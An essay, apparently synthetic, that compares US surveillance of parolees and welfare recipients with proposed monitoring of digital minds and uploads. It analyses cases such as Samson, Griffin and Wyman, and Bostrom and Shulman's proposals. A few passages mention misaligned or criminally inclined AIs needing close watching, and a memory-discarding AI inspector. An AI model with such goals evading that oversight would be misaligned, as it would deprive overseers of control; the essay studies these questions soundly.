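# Surveillance of parolees, welfare recipients, immigrants and registered offenders as a precedent for monitoring digital minds

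## What a surveillance tier is, and why one is proposed for digital minds

A surveillance tier is a set of powers to watch or search the members of a legal class under weaker limits than apply to everyone else. States have long applied such tiers to parolees, welfare recipients, immigrants and registered offenders. Officers can often search a parolee, who has been released from prison before the end of his sentence, on grounds that would not justify searching his neighbour. More recently, some philosophers have argued that computers may one day run minds, and that the state would then need the power to look inside those computers. The human classes are the nearest precedent for how such a power would affect the minds inside them.

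A surveillance tier covers people because they belong to a class. When the police follow a suspect, they act on individualised suspicion, meaning specific reasons to think that this person has done wrong, and they are supposed to stop if those reasons fall away. Surveillance of everyone, such as cameras in a railway station, needs no suspicion, but it also covers voters and legislators, which gives them a motive to limit it. A tier needs no suspicion either, and it doesn't affect people outside the class. Tiers differ in how much individual circumstances count. Some provide individual review, in which a court or other body decides whether the particular person needs watching. Most have a way out, meaning an event or procedure that ends a person's membership, such as the end of a sentence.

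### The ordinary rules on searches and privacy

In the United States, a surveillance tier departs from the Fourth Amendment. The amendment, as quoted by the Historical Society of the New York Courts in *Fourth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". It allows a warrant only upon probable cause, supported by oath, and the warrant must specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Probable cause means, roughly, a factual basis for expecting that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A magistrate independent of the police must decide whether it exists.

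American courts usually decide Fourth Amendment questions in two steps. First, they ask whether the government's act was a search, which depends on whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that society accepts as legitimate. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* traces this test to *Katz v. United States* (1967). If the act was a search, the courts then ask whether it was reasonable, which generally requires a warrant when the police are looking for evidence of a crime.

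In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people can have a claim to privacy in phone location records that a company stores. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google supplied anonymous records, then fuller movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that Chatrie had lost his claim to privacy by letting Google keep the records, and that the data covered too short a period to count. The Court rejected both arguments. It likened the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people store on a company's servers and still reasonably regard as their own. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant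 satisfied probable cause and particularity.

The ruling is of some use to a digital mind, because a mind on a rented server would also be data on somebody else's machine, although the Court was not considering digital minds. Another part of the reasoning is less helpful. The Court repeated a concern from *Carpenter v. United States*, an earlier case on phone tracking, that this sort of surveillance "runs against everyone" and not only against people under investigation, and a power confined to one class would not raise that concern.

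Both steps are less firm than the outline suggests. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but did not join the Court's opinion, because he finds no basis for the expectation-of-privacy test in the Constitution's text or history, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender reports in *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). According to Justia's *Scope of the Amendment*, by 1992 the rule that a search needs a warrant, with narrow exceptions, no longer normally prevailed over a general inquiry into reasonableness, and the exceptions have multiplied. A government that wants a tier can therefore argue either that members of the class can expect less privacy or that searching them without a warrant is reasonable.

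European law starts from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law, for a listed aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and where "necessary in a democratic society". The *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that "necessary" is stricter than "useful" or "desirable". The state must show a pressing social need, and the measure must be proportionate to its aim. The standard for secret surveillance is higher still. In *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, an English court quoted the European Court's rule that such powers are tolerable under the Convention only where they are strictly necessary for safeguarding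 democratic institutions and there are effective guarantees against abuse.

Article 8 does not rule out measures against whole classes. A state may adopt a general measure that applies to situations defined in advance, whatever the facts of the individual case, even if some hard cases result. To judge whether such a measure is proportionate, the European Court of Human Rights looks closely at how well the national parliament and courts examined the need for it. The Court does not accept this approach where a person could lose her only home, because such a serious intrusion normally requires a decision on each case. The *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* describes two relevant rulings on surveillance. The Court found no violation when Germany tracked a suspected terrorist by GPS, but it did find one when police entered a man in a secret surveillance database and tracked his movements because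 he belonged to a human rights organisation. The facts of these cases are too different to establish a rule against class surveillance, but the rulings do show that membership of a group can be a poor substitute for suspicion.

### Digital minds and uploads

*Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, defines a digital mind as a conscious being whose mental life comes from computation on inorganic material, such as silicon, rather than from a brain. A looser usage covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether or not it is conscious. The looser usage suits a legal question better, since the police would need to know whom they may search long before philosophers agreed on which minds are conscious.

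Developers might build an AI system that has such a mind, or engineers might copy a particular human brain in enough detail for the copy to run on a computer. The copy is called an upload, or whole brain emulation. Nobody has made an upload, and no state recognises an AI system as a person.

Whether either kind could be conscious is disputed, and some theories of consciousness rule it out. Mogensen and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Butlin and other philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, who concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. They also thought that people could realistically build conscious systems in the near term if the right computations are enough for consciousness. AI has changed a good deal since 2023, so the first conclusion is more likely to be out of date than the second. Public opinion on legal status is also unsettled.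 In Martínez and Winter's 2021 survey of American adults, only about a third accepted, or leaned towards, the view that sentient AI systems should be legal persons.

### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote two papers on how humans and digital minds might share a society. The earlier one, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), is about population and resources, and proposes no surveillance. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. They could then exhaust a universal basic income or outvote everybody else. They could probably also think thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

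The remedies in that paper are limits on copying and on the political weight of copies. For instance, someone who duplicates himself might have to share his voting power with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom test each limit by asking whether it would be acceptable for humans in the same position. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would restrict how fast anyone could reproduce, so a similar restriction on minds that copy themselves may be acceptable. The test ties each burden to an ability, so a government could not use it to justify burdening a digital mind who lacks that ability. They also warn that anyone who defends special privileges for humans should ask whether the defence resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy.

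In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) go further, although they offer their propositions "very tentatively" and decline to endorse them officially. Their broadest proposition is that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers. Some of their reasons concern the protection of digital minds, whom an owner could imprison or mistreat unseen. Others concern ordinary law enforcement. Software piracy could amount to kidnapping when the software is a person, and labour, gambling and drug laws may have to apply inside computers once most citizens and most business are there.

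Two further propositions concern the minds themselves. The first is that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those their makers intended, and AIs with criminal intentions might be highly dangerous "in some phases of the transition" to machine intelligence, so the state may need to watch them closely. The second is that regulators may have to monitor harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thinking, because an AI might be able to create conscious beings in its own mind and abuse them there, which Bostrom and Shulman call "mind crime". No surveillance tier for humans has an equivalent, since officers cannot inspect a parolee's thoughts.

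As a safeguard, they suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the machine, report whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discard its memory of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that all parties could verify how it works. Such an inspector might well prevent leaks, but the search would still fall under European law. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on investigatory powers in Britain, explains that Article 8 applies as soon as the authorities collect, store and filter material, even without human intervention. A state that used this kind of inspector would have a better argument on proportionality, but it would still have to show the pressing need.

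None of these propositions would create a permanent surveillance tier for everyone who runs on a computer. Hardware monitoring would apply to machines, whoever owns them, and close surveillance would apply to dangerous AIs for a period. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest compensating misaligned AIs for restrictions placed on them for public safety, particularly once the need for intense measures has passed. They defend the principle that substrate alone makes no difference to moral status, in part to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". The permanent tier is an inference from their proposals, but it follows easily. A human comes under a power to monitor computers only while she is using one, whereas a person who lives on a computer is under it all the time.

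Mogensen and colleagues see the danger but do not propose the policy. They fear that people who come to regard digital minds much like characters in a computer game may surveil, deceive, copy and destroy them in ways that would gravely violate rights if done to humans. They think an AI might be seriously wronged by makers who kept it under constant surveillance and repeatedly altered its memory and goals, even if it suffered little. But they concede that moral consideration for the most advanced systems could make it harder to ensure that those systems are safe. This safety concern is the best reason for watching AI systems closely, and its strength depends on what the systems can do.

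### Where AI systems start from

An AI system is currently a product, and the company that operates it may keep and read records of what it did. The company may also examine the system's internal states through interpretability research, which studies the processing inside trained networks. Users may have privacy claims over what they typed, but the system has none. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that current training procedures would be extremely unethical if used on humans, because they involve no informed consent, no provision for release if a system comes to want it, and no oversight by an authority responsible for the system's welfare.

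Parolees had ordinary privacy before their convictions, as welfare recipients did before they applied, and the state had to give a reason, however thin, for taking some of it away. A digital mind would begin with no privacy, so somebody would have to make the case for granting it any. That case could be hard to win under the American test, because what society accepts as a reasonable expectation of privacy depends partly on what people are used to. By the time a court heard the claim, engineers would have spent years reading the internal states of similar systems. Such routine exposure may not defeat the claim, however. In *Chatrie*, Google's users had also routinely exposed their movements to a company, but the Court gave more weight to how much those records reveal about a person's life.

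### The uploaded citizen

Testing whether substrate could justify a surveillance tier requires a case in which nothing else could. Suppose a citizen with no criminal record becomes an upload. There is one copy of her. She runs at human speed, has the same abilities as before, and pays for her own computing. Suppose also that the law accepts her as the same citizen, which no court has had to decide.

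A statute now allows the state to read her running mind at any time, without suspicion, for as long as she exists. Reading a running mind means inspecting the states that carry her memories, intentions and unspoken thoughts as they change, which goes well beyond opening her messages or tracking her movements. Nobody knows whether an upload's states could be read this way, but the case assumes they can. The statute covers everyone who runs on a computer, so she gets no individual review. She also cannot leave the tier, and since an upload need not age, she could remain in it for longer than any human lives. In European terms, the statute is a general measure. If the loss of a home normally requires a decision on the individual case, it is hard to see why access to a mind would require less.

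A government could not give its usual reasons for monitoring her. She has committed no offence, receives no benefit to which the state could attach conditions, and is not a foreigner. She exists as a single copy and runs at human speed, so she also has none of the powers for which Shulman and Bostrom would write special rules. A defender of the tier will surely point out that her abilities might not stay at the human level outside the thought experiment, since software that runs at human speed on one machine may run faster on another. That is a reason to monitor how much computing power she buys, but monitoring her thoughts would need a further argument.

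In a variant of this case, the uploaded citizen is replaced by an AI system that the law later recognises as a person. Like her, it has a clean record, exists as a single copy, has human speed and abilities, and can pay for its computing. The two differ only in their pasts. She had full privacy as a biological human and lost it when she uploaded, so a court can ask the state to justify the loss. The AI system never had privacy, and its developer may already hold years of its records, including its internal states. A legislature could put it in a surveillance tier without passing a surveillance law, by recognising it as a person and leaving the existing access in place.

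## Parole and probation, where a sentence reduces privacy

American states supervise many convicted people outside prison. Parolees must obey certain rules until their sentences end, while probationers serve a sentence of supervision, usually in place of prison. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court gave parolees the right to a hearing before the state could send them back to prison. In 2006, in *Samson v. California*, the Court allowed a police officer to search a parolee without a reason to suspect him.

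### How the limits weakened

*Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) concerned a parolee's right to a hearing rather than a search. Iowa had paroled Morrissey, who had been convicted of a cheque offence, and seven months later sent him back to prison based on his parole officer's written report. The report accused him of buying a car under a false name and failing to say where he lived, among other things. He said he had received no hearing. The Court held that due process required a prompt inquiry near the place of arrest, and then a hearing before a neutral body at which the parolee could see the evidence and call witnesses.

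Chief Justice Burger described parole in two ways, which later judges quoted on opposing sides. He called it "an established variation on imprisonment", but he also wrote that a parolee's condition is "very different from that of confinement in a prison", since a parolee can hold a job, live with his family and form lasting attachments. Morrissey won because the Court found this freedom close enough to ordinary liberty that the state could not end it without hearing from him.

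The Supreme Court considered the search of a probationer's home in *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987). A police detective had told a probation supervisor that there were, or might be, guns in Joseph Griffin's apartment. Probation officers searched it without a warrant and found a handgun. A state regulation allowed such searches on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than probable cause. The Court upheld the search by five votes to four under the special needs doctrine. This doctrine permits some searches without a warrant or probable cause when the government has a purpose beyond normal law enforcement and meeting the usual requirements would be impractical. The Court had already applied it to schools and government offices.

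Justice Scalia's reasoning relied heavily on the probation officer's job. The officer knows the probationer's life and character, and must counsel him and consider his welfare as well as the public's. Their relationship is therefore not entirely adversarial, and Scalia compared the search to a parent's search of a child's room. He also placed probation on a continuum of punishments from solitary confinement to a few hours of community service. He cited research suggesting that closer supervision could reduce reoffending, a claim that trials of intensive supervision later tested. Justice Blackmun, in dissent, accepted the lower standard of suspicion but would have kept the warrant requirement. The supervisor had waited two or three hours before the search, which was long enough to get a warrant, and Blackmun doubted that a power to search would help an officer win a probationer's trust.

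In *United States v. Knights* (2001), the Supreme Court's reasoning no longer depended on the probation officer's special role. Mark Knights, on probation in California for a drug offence, had signed an order allowing any probation or law enforcement officer to search him or his home at any time, with or without cause. Three days after his probation began, somebody set fire to a power company's transformer. A detective watching Knights's apartment saw Knights's friend carry out what looked like pipe bombs, and then found explosive materials in the friend's truck. The detective searched the apartment without a warrant.

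A unanimous Court upheld the search under a general balancing test, which weighs the intrusion on privacy against the government's need for the search, rather than under the special needs doctrine. Under that test, it did not matter that the detective was investigating a crime and had no part in supervising Knights. The Court held that the detective needed only reasonable suspicion, which is a concrete basis for suspecting a particular person but less than probable cause. Because he had it, the Court left open whether an officer could search a probationer without any suspicion. Knights had also received a form of individual review, since the judge who sentenced him had decided that the search condition was necessary.

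### The search of Donald Samson

California's legislature removed that review for parolees in 1996. Under the new statute, every prisoner seeking parole had to agree in writing to searches by parole officers or police at any time, "with or without cause". Donald Samson, who had been convicted of possessing a firearm as a felon, signed the agreement and was on parole in September 2002. Officer Alex Rohleder of the San Bruno police saw him walking down a street with a woman and a small child. Rohleder knew Samson was on parole and thought there might be a warrant for his arrest. Samson said there was none, and Rohleder confirmed this by police radio.

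Rohleder searched him anyway and found methamphetamine in a cigarette box in his breast pocket. A jury convicted Samson of possession, and given his earlier felony record, the trial court sentenced him to seven years in prison. Rohleder's testimony appears in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, filed in support of California. He said he wanted to make sure that Samson was obeying the law, and added, "It's a privilege for him to be out here." He also said that he searched parolees regularly, though not every time, and would have let Samson go if he had found nothing.

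The Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, argued that parole is closer to imprisonment than probation is on the continuum of punishments, so parolees can expect less privacy than probationers. A California parolee remained in the legal custody of the Department of Corrections until his term ended. He had to take drug tests, meet his parole officer, avoid other felons, and ask permission to travel more than 50 miles from home. Thomas concluded from the reach of these conditions that parolees have "severely diminished expectations of privacy by virtue of their status alone".

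Thomas also noted that Samson had signed a form that clearly stated the search condition. Given both this notice and Samson's status as a parolee, Thomas found that Samson had no expectation of privacy that society would recognise as legitimate.

Against the parolee's privacy, the Court weighed the state's interest in preventing crime and returning parolees to normal life. California had more than 130,000 released parolees in November 2005, and Thomas gave their recidivism rate as 68 to 70 percent. He inferred that most parolees were poorly prepared for release and needed intense supervision. He also argued that requiring officers to have suspicion before a search would make it easier for parolees to anticipate searches and hide evidence.

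The return rate is weaker evidence for searches than it looks. According to the state report that Thomas cited, 68 percent of adult parolees went back to prison, 55 percent for a parole violation and 13 percent for a new felony. Parole violations accounted for about four fifths of the returns, and many of the acts that violate parole are legal for everyone else. In *They Released Me From My Cage... But They Still Keep Me Handcuffed*, Binnall writes that when he was a law student on parole after a fatal drunk-driving accident, drinking a beer at home could have sent him back to prison. The return rate partly measures how many rules a state imposes and how strictly it enforces them. A state could raise the rate by adding rules, then cite the higher rate as a reason for more searches.

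But the 13 percent figure probably understates serious reoffending. The Court noted in *Morrissey* that when a parolee is accused of a new crime, the authorities often prefer revoking his parole to prosecuting him, because revocation requires less proof. Some of the 55 percent may well have committed crimes they were never charged with. The 70 percent figure comes from a separate policy brief, which reported that 70 percent of paroled felons "reoffend within 18 months", and the opinion does not explain what counted as reoffending. The numbers justify concern about parolees as a group, but they don't show how many of them needed to be subject to search at any time.

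Binnall tries to show that parolees are less of a threat than probationers. By his count, new crimes by probationers led to 16,518 prison admissions in California in 2002, compared with 14,328 for parolees. But these are totals, and we can't tell which group is more likely to offend without knowing the size of each.

### Stevens's dissent and the majority's replies

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Souter and Breyer, called the decision "an unprecedented curtailment of liberty". He thought the majority had wrongly reasoned that because prisoners have no legitimate expectation of privacy and parolees are like prisoners, parolees have none either. The premise about prisoners came from *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), in which the Court held that a prisoner cannot reasonably expect privacy in his cell. But the Court based that rule on the need to keep a prison secure and the people inside it safe,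 which doesn't apply to a man walking down a street in San Bruno. Stevens also rejected the idea that losing privacy is part of a convict's punishment. To his knowledge, the Court had never approved a search as punishment.

Thomas replied that he had not equated parolees with prisoners. If he had, he could have decided the case under *Hudson* alone, without any balancing. This answers the charge formally, but in practice little weighed in Samson's favor, because the Court had already found that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy.

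Stevens's most general objection was that the majority's reasoning was circular. To decide what expectation of privacy society would accept as legitimate, the majority relied partly on the search condition, the rule Samson was challenging. If a rule can lower the expectation against which a court judges it, any rule will pass as long as the government announces it clearly.

Stevens used an example from *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 case. Suppose the government announced on national television that its officers could now enter any home without a warrant. People who heard the announcement would have good reason to stop expecting privacy at home, but it would not make the searches lawful. People's actual expectations therefore cannot determine how much privacy they are entitled to expect. Stevens added that, with one or two arguable exceptions, neither the federal government nor any other state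 searched parolees as California did, which suggested that society placed some value on their privacy.

Thomas dismissed the comparison with other states as having little relevance to California's needs, and did not answer the television example. Relying on status alone, without the signed form, would not remove the circularity in his opinion, because he measured status by the extent of the other parole conditions, which the state also wrote. The better defence is that a court convicted the parolee under the safeguards of criminal law before any of the conditions applied to him, and his sentence limits how long the conditions can last.

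California had also argued that Samson consented to the search. Stevens called this a fiction. A prisoner who refused to sign would stay in prison, where guards could search him without suspicion, and one who signed would face the same searches outside. The majority did not rely on consent, so the signature mattered only as proof that Samson knew the rule, which the viewers in the television example would also know.

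Stevens also objected to the lack of safeguards. In earlier special needs cases, the Court had allowed searches without suspicion only under rules meant to stop officers choosing their targets at will. California's condition applied to all parolees, whatever their crimes or their risk of reoffending, and any officer could use it. Stevens said the case might have been different if only Samson's parole officer had held the power, or if a court or parole board had imposed the condition after considering his history. He also noted that possessing a small amount of drugs would not have been grounds for revoking Samson's parole. The legislature had presumably decided that returning parolees to prison for simple possession did not help to reform them, yet Samson went back for seven years because of the search.

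The majority's main reply was that California already prohibited "arbitrary, capricious or harassing" searches. State law also required the officer to know that the person was on parole. Thomas wrote that the Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable but does not always require individualised suspicion. He added that the Court had never limited suspicionless searches to special needs and similar programmes.

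Stevens thought the state ban on arbitrary searches could not achieve its aim without a requirement of suspicion, because that requirement was what protected people from such searches. The lower court's treatment of Samson supports his view. According to the Department of Justice's brief, the California appeal court counted Rohleder's custom of searching parolees as evidence that he was not harassing Samson. On that reasoning, parolees would find it harder to prove harassment by an officer who searches many of them.

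### How later courts have applied *Samson*

Many of the later decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It has extended *Samson* to federal supervised release, which is supervision that follows a prison term. In *United States v. Tommy Leonard*, the court held that a condition allowing searches without suspicion did not violate the Fourth Amendment. But it sent the condition back to the trial court because the condition covered Leonard's electronic devices and their data.

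Other rulings deal with mistakes about who or what an officer may search. In 2023, as Justia's *USA v. Christian Estrella* reports, the Ninth Circuit held that an officer must have probable cause to believe that a person is on active parole before searching him under a parole condition. The court applied a similar rule to homes in *USA v. Barry* (2025), after police followed an anonymous tip and searched an apartment without a warrant while Ryan Barry was under supervision following his release. Bloomberg Law's *Warrantless Search of Man on Probation Upheld by Circuit Panel* (2025) reports that the search was lawful because the police had probable cause to believe he lived there. The court distinguished a 2013 case in which it had ruled against the search of a parolee subject to search conditions. These rules mostly protect people who are not under supervision, such as a former parolee or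 a stranger whose home the police mistake for a parolee's, and they give a current parolee no protection against a search at his real address.

Phones and computers have caused more difficulty because they hold far more of a person's life than a cigarette box does. Lynch's *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Fourth Amendment Right* criticised *Samson* for exposing whole classes of people to searches without cause, and pointed out that police in Arkansas could search a parolee's computer for pornography that was legal to own. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the search of a phone belonging to a Californian parolee named Payne. Officers had unlocked it with his thumbprint, although the special parole condition requiring him to surrender devices and passcodes did not mention fingerprints. The court held that California's general condition covered the phone anyway. In a passage quoted by The Briefing Room,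 a police-training site, it reasoned that the written condition had put Payne on notice and he therefore had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the phone's contents, which is the reasoning Stevens had called circular.

The Ninth Circuit was more cautious in August 2026, in a civil case about a probationer named Olmos. The defendants relied on a guideline covering "any personal or professional computers". The court found no evidence that this guideline was part of his sentence, and saw a factual dispute over whether it applied to phones. Even without those problems, it said, the guideline did not clearly and unambiguously authorise a search without suspicion. The court also repeated its concern about how intrusive phone searches are, even for probationers. But requiring clear wording gives only modest protection, since a legislature can write a clearer rule.

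In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, the special needs doctrine remains an alternative to *Samson*. According to a case summary by CaseMine, a legal database, one ruling cited the court's 2025 decision in *United States v. Robinson* for the point that special needs can justify a condition allowing searches without suspicion if the evidence in the case supports it. Requiring such evidence could restore some of the individual review that California removed. Federal trial judges can also impose search conditions on individual offenders. In *United States v. Hansen* (2026), a judge imposed a condition allowing searches without a warrant or suspicion during supervised release.

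### Applying the ground to the uploaded citizen

The uploaded citizen has no conviction, so she is not on the continuum of punishments, and the state cannot treat her freedom as part of a sentence she is still serving. A parolee's surveillance ends with his term, but the statute that allows her to be monitored has no end date. *Samson* does not authorise a search of her, because its holding covers parolees and its account of the state's interest depends on their record of reoffending.

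A government that wanted to watch her could still use the phrase "status alone". A legislature could declare that every hosted mind is subject to inspection, and forbid companies to run any mind that had not signed a form accepting this. She would then know the rule as clearly as Samson did. A court that relied on notice, as the Ninth Circuit did with Payne's phone, might find that she had no legitimate expectation of privacy in her own thoughts. The television example answers this reasoning even better than it did in *Samson*, because she has no conviction to justify treating her differently from the people in their homes.

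Her consent might be more real than Samson's. If the statute existed before she uploaded, she could have stayed biological and kept her privacy, while he faced searches whether he signed or not. That argument weakens if uploading was her only alternative to death, and fails if the statute came later. It would not apply to the AI system in the variant case, because that system never had a biological life it could have kept.

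The government would also have no recidivism rate to cite, but it could soon create a similar figure. If the statute required hosted minds to report every change of server and every purchase of computing power, some would miss a deadline, and officials could count those breaches as evidence that hosted minds break the law. California's figures show why officials should count harm to other people separately from breaches of the tier's own rules.

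Some of Stevens's objections would be less useful to her. He worried about officers choosing targets at will, but software that continuously read every hosted mind would not choose targets. Such monitoring could comply with a ban on arbitrary or harassing searches and still be far more intrusive than the search of Samson. The circularity objection would still apply, because it does not depend on how evenly the state searches.

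Special needs may be the easier doctrine to extend to the uploaded citizen, since it has never required a conviction. The Court in *Griffin* listed regulated industries alongside schools and probation, and a government could regulate the hosting of minds as an industry. It could then inspect the machines for a purpose beyond ordinary policing, such as finding minds whose owners mistreat them, which is one of Bostrom and Shulman's reasons for monitoring hardware. Blackmun's dissent in *Griffin* argued that the reasoning the Court had used to allow warrantless inspections of businesses such as mines and gun dealers did not extend to a home. The same objection might apply to the server that runs the uploaded citizen, because she lives there even though it is business premises to the company that owns it.

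## Welfare, where inspection is a condition of the benefit

Welfare recipients, unlike parolees, have no conviction to justify a search, so governments that inspect their homes usually argue that the public is paying and may attach conditions to its money. In the United States this argument rests on *Wyman v. James* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed New York to stop a mother's aid because she would not let a caseworker into her home.

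### Barbara James and the home visit

Barbara James and her young son Maurice lived in New York City solely on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme of cash payments to poor families. She had let a caseworker into her home when she applied, shortly before Maurice's birth in 1967. Two years later a caseworker wrote that she would visit in a few days. James replied that she would give any information "reasonable and relevant" to her need for help, but not at home. She repeated the offer at a hearing, where she appeared with a lawyer. The city ended her payments anyway, because state rules required caseworkers to visit recipients' homes.

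The Supreme Court ruled against James by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, held that the visit was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because entry was not forced and refusing was not a crime. If James refused, the caseworker stayed outside and the payments stopped. He also held that even if the visit was a search, it was reasonable. Justice White agreed that it was reasonable but did not join the part of the opinion denying that it was a search, so only five justices supported that part.

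Blackmun gave eleven reasons for finding the visit reasonable. He put the dependent child first, and said he would hesitate to rank the child's needs below "what the mother claims as her rights". He then argued that the agency held tax funds in trust and had to make sure they reached the right people. Private donors expect to know how their money is used, he reasoned, and the public may expect at least as much.

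He also doubted that documents, or interviews held elsewhere, could always prove that a child lived in the home, which was a condition of the aid. He gave weight to how the visits were conducted. James had received several days' notice, and the rules forbade forced entry, snooping and visits outside working hours. The visitor was a caseworker whose job was to help, not a police officer. A warrant might have been worse for James, because it could have let officials enter by force and without notice.

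Blackmun compared James to a taxpayer who may refuse to show an auditor proof of a deduction but loses the deduction if he does. James was equally free to refuse, and in Blackmun's view the loss of her aid followed from her choice.

Some of these premises looked doubtful on the Court's own record. Twelve other recipients swore, in nearly identical affidavits, that caseworkers usually came without notice. The caseworkers' union told the Court that its members had poor training or none. Blackmun acknowledged both points in footnotes, but they did not change his conclusion. He also wrote that James wanted "to avoid questions of any kind", although she had repeatedly offered to answer them elsewhere.

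The comparison with charity is weak for a different reason. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private donors, so a donor who insists on seeing the kitchen doesn't violate the Constitution. The comparison shows that people who give money reasonably want to know where it goes, but not which methods the government may use to find out.

### Farmers, taxpayers and the duty to account

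Justice Douglas, in dissent, asked whether the government may use its spending to "buy up" constitutional rights. He pointed out that a great many people besides James lived partly on public money. In 1969 the government had paid farmers almost $4 billion, in part for not growing certain crops, and nearly 129,000 of them had received $5,000 or more. Douglas asked whether the Court would have taken the same approach to "a prominent, affluent cotton or wheat farmer". He would have required a warrant to enter James's home, just as he would for a government contractor's home. He saw no emergency that excused entering without one, since neither the mother nor the baby was going to disappear.

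Douglas also relied on earlier cases about the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which the government sometimes may not require people to give up a right in return for a benefit, even one it had no duty to provide. South Carolina, for example, had refused unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays, and the Court had ruled for her even though nobody had forced her to work on her Sabbath either.

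Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, attacked the majority's reasons. He wrote that child abuse happens in homes of every income, and that the majority would surely not approve compulsory visits to all of them. New York did not even require the caseworker to see the child. He also rejected the comparison to a taxpayer who refuses to produce proof, because James had offered the city any documents it wanted. He thought a true parallel would be a rule that anyone claiming a tax exemption for a dependant must let a trained agent into the home to question the family, and he expected universal outrage at such a rule.

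He also compared what people lost by refusing an inspection. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court had protected a commercial warehouse owner who refused to let in a fire inspector. The majority distinguished that case because the owner had been prosecuted and James had not. But the owner's penalty was a suspended $100 fine, while James lost her only means of support.

The defence of inspection is stronger than the charity comparison suggests, because taxpayers cannot decline to contribute and every payment to someone who doesn't qualify leaves less for those who do. If a programme pays only families with a child at home, somebody has to check that the child is there. This is also the best answer to Douglas, since James's entitlement depended on who lived in her home, whereas an inspector can count a farmer's fields without entering his house.

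Marshall's example is harder to answer, because an exemption for a dependant also depends on facts about a family. A false claim costs the treasury money in either case, though a defender might say that the exemption lets a taxpayer keep her own money, whereas James received other people's. Tax officials check such claims mainly with documents. James did have a duty to account for public money, and she had offered to meet it, but she disputed whether the state could insist that she do so in her home.

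### San Diego's fraud investigators

Blackmun did not extend the ruling to early-morning raids on recipients' homes, which officials elsewhere had carried out. He said that such facts would make "another case for another day". In *Sanchez v. County of San Diego* (2006), the Ninth Circuit considered how far the ruling reached. Under a programme called Project 100%, San Diego County had since 1997 sent investigators to the home of every applicant for cash aid whose application raised no suspicion of fraud.

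The investigators worked for the district attorney's fraud division. They were sworn peace officers, though they wore plain clothes and carried no guns. Applicants knew that an investigator would visit, generally within ten days and during business hours, but not exactly when. The investigator interviewed the applicant and then walked through the home, checking what assets she had, whether she had an eligible child, whether she lived in California, and whether an "absent" parent was living in the home. He could ask to look inside closets and cabinets. If she refused the visit, the county generally denied her application.

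The same division investigated applicants who did arouse suspicion, but separately from Project 100%. Markovitz (2025) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Project 100%* that those investigations might or might not include a home search. So an applicant under suspicion might avoid the search that every other applicant had to accept to get the money. Markovitz, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later fought the programme in the state courts.

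The Ninth Circuit upheld Project 100% by two votes to one. The majority considered itself bound by *Wyman* because applicants could refuse the visit and the only penalty was the loss of benefits. The visitors were peace officers, but the majority thought this did not matter because their purpose was still to verify eligibility. It also found the visits reasonable under the special needs doctrine. It cited *Griffin*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld the search of a probationer's home, as showing that a person's relationship with the state could reduce her privacy even in her own home.

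Judge Fisher, dissenting, replied that Griffin had a conviction and these applicants had done nothing wrong. Blackmun had described a caseworker who was there to help, but the San Diego investigators were trained not to give applicants advice. Fisher also cited *United States v. Scott*, in which the same court had required probable cause to search a man released while awaiting trial. People charged with crimes now had more protection than people applying for welfare. When the court declined to rehear *Sanchez v. County of San Diego* in 2007, Judge Pregerson dissented, calling the decision "an assault on our country's poor".

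The court's majority found no evidence of abusive behaviour during the visits, and only one instance of an investigator looking in a laundry basket, at the applicant's own suggestion. According to the ACLU of San Diego, which represented the plaintiffs, an investigator came to Rocio Sanchez's back door while she was moving in, asked why she and her husband had separated, and questioned her about a man's shirt and shoes that belonged to her brother. Markovitz reports that investigators treated extra toothbrushes and boxer shorts as signs of undeclared income, and did not have to record their reasoning. Both of these accounts come from opponents of the programme, but in the court's version too, an officer was inspecting a home for signs of who slept there.

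The evidence that the visits worked was thin. San Diego showed that its overall denial rate had risen from 40.6 to 47.7 percent over the five years in which it introduced the programme, and that withdrawals had risen by another 4 to 5 percent. The court took this as support for the programme. But both figures would also rise if the programme frightened away people who qualified, because an applicant could be denied benefits for refusing the visit, and an eligible mother might withdraw because she was afraid of it. Markovitz quotes a welfare specialist at a local college who remembered students withdrawing for that reason.

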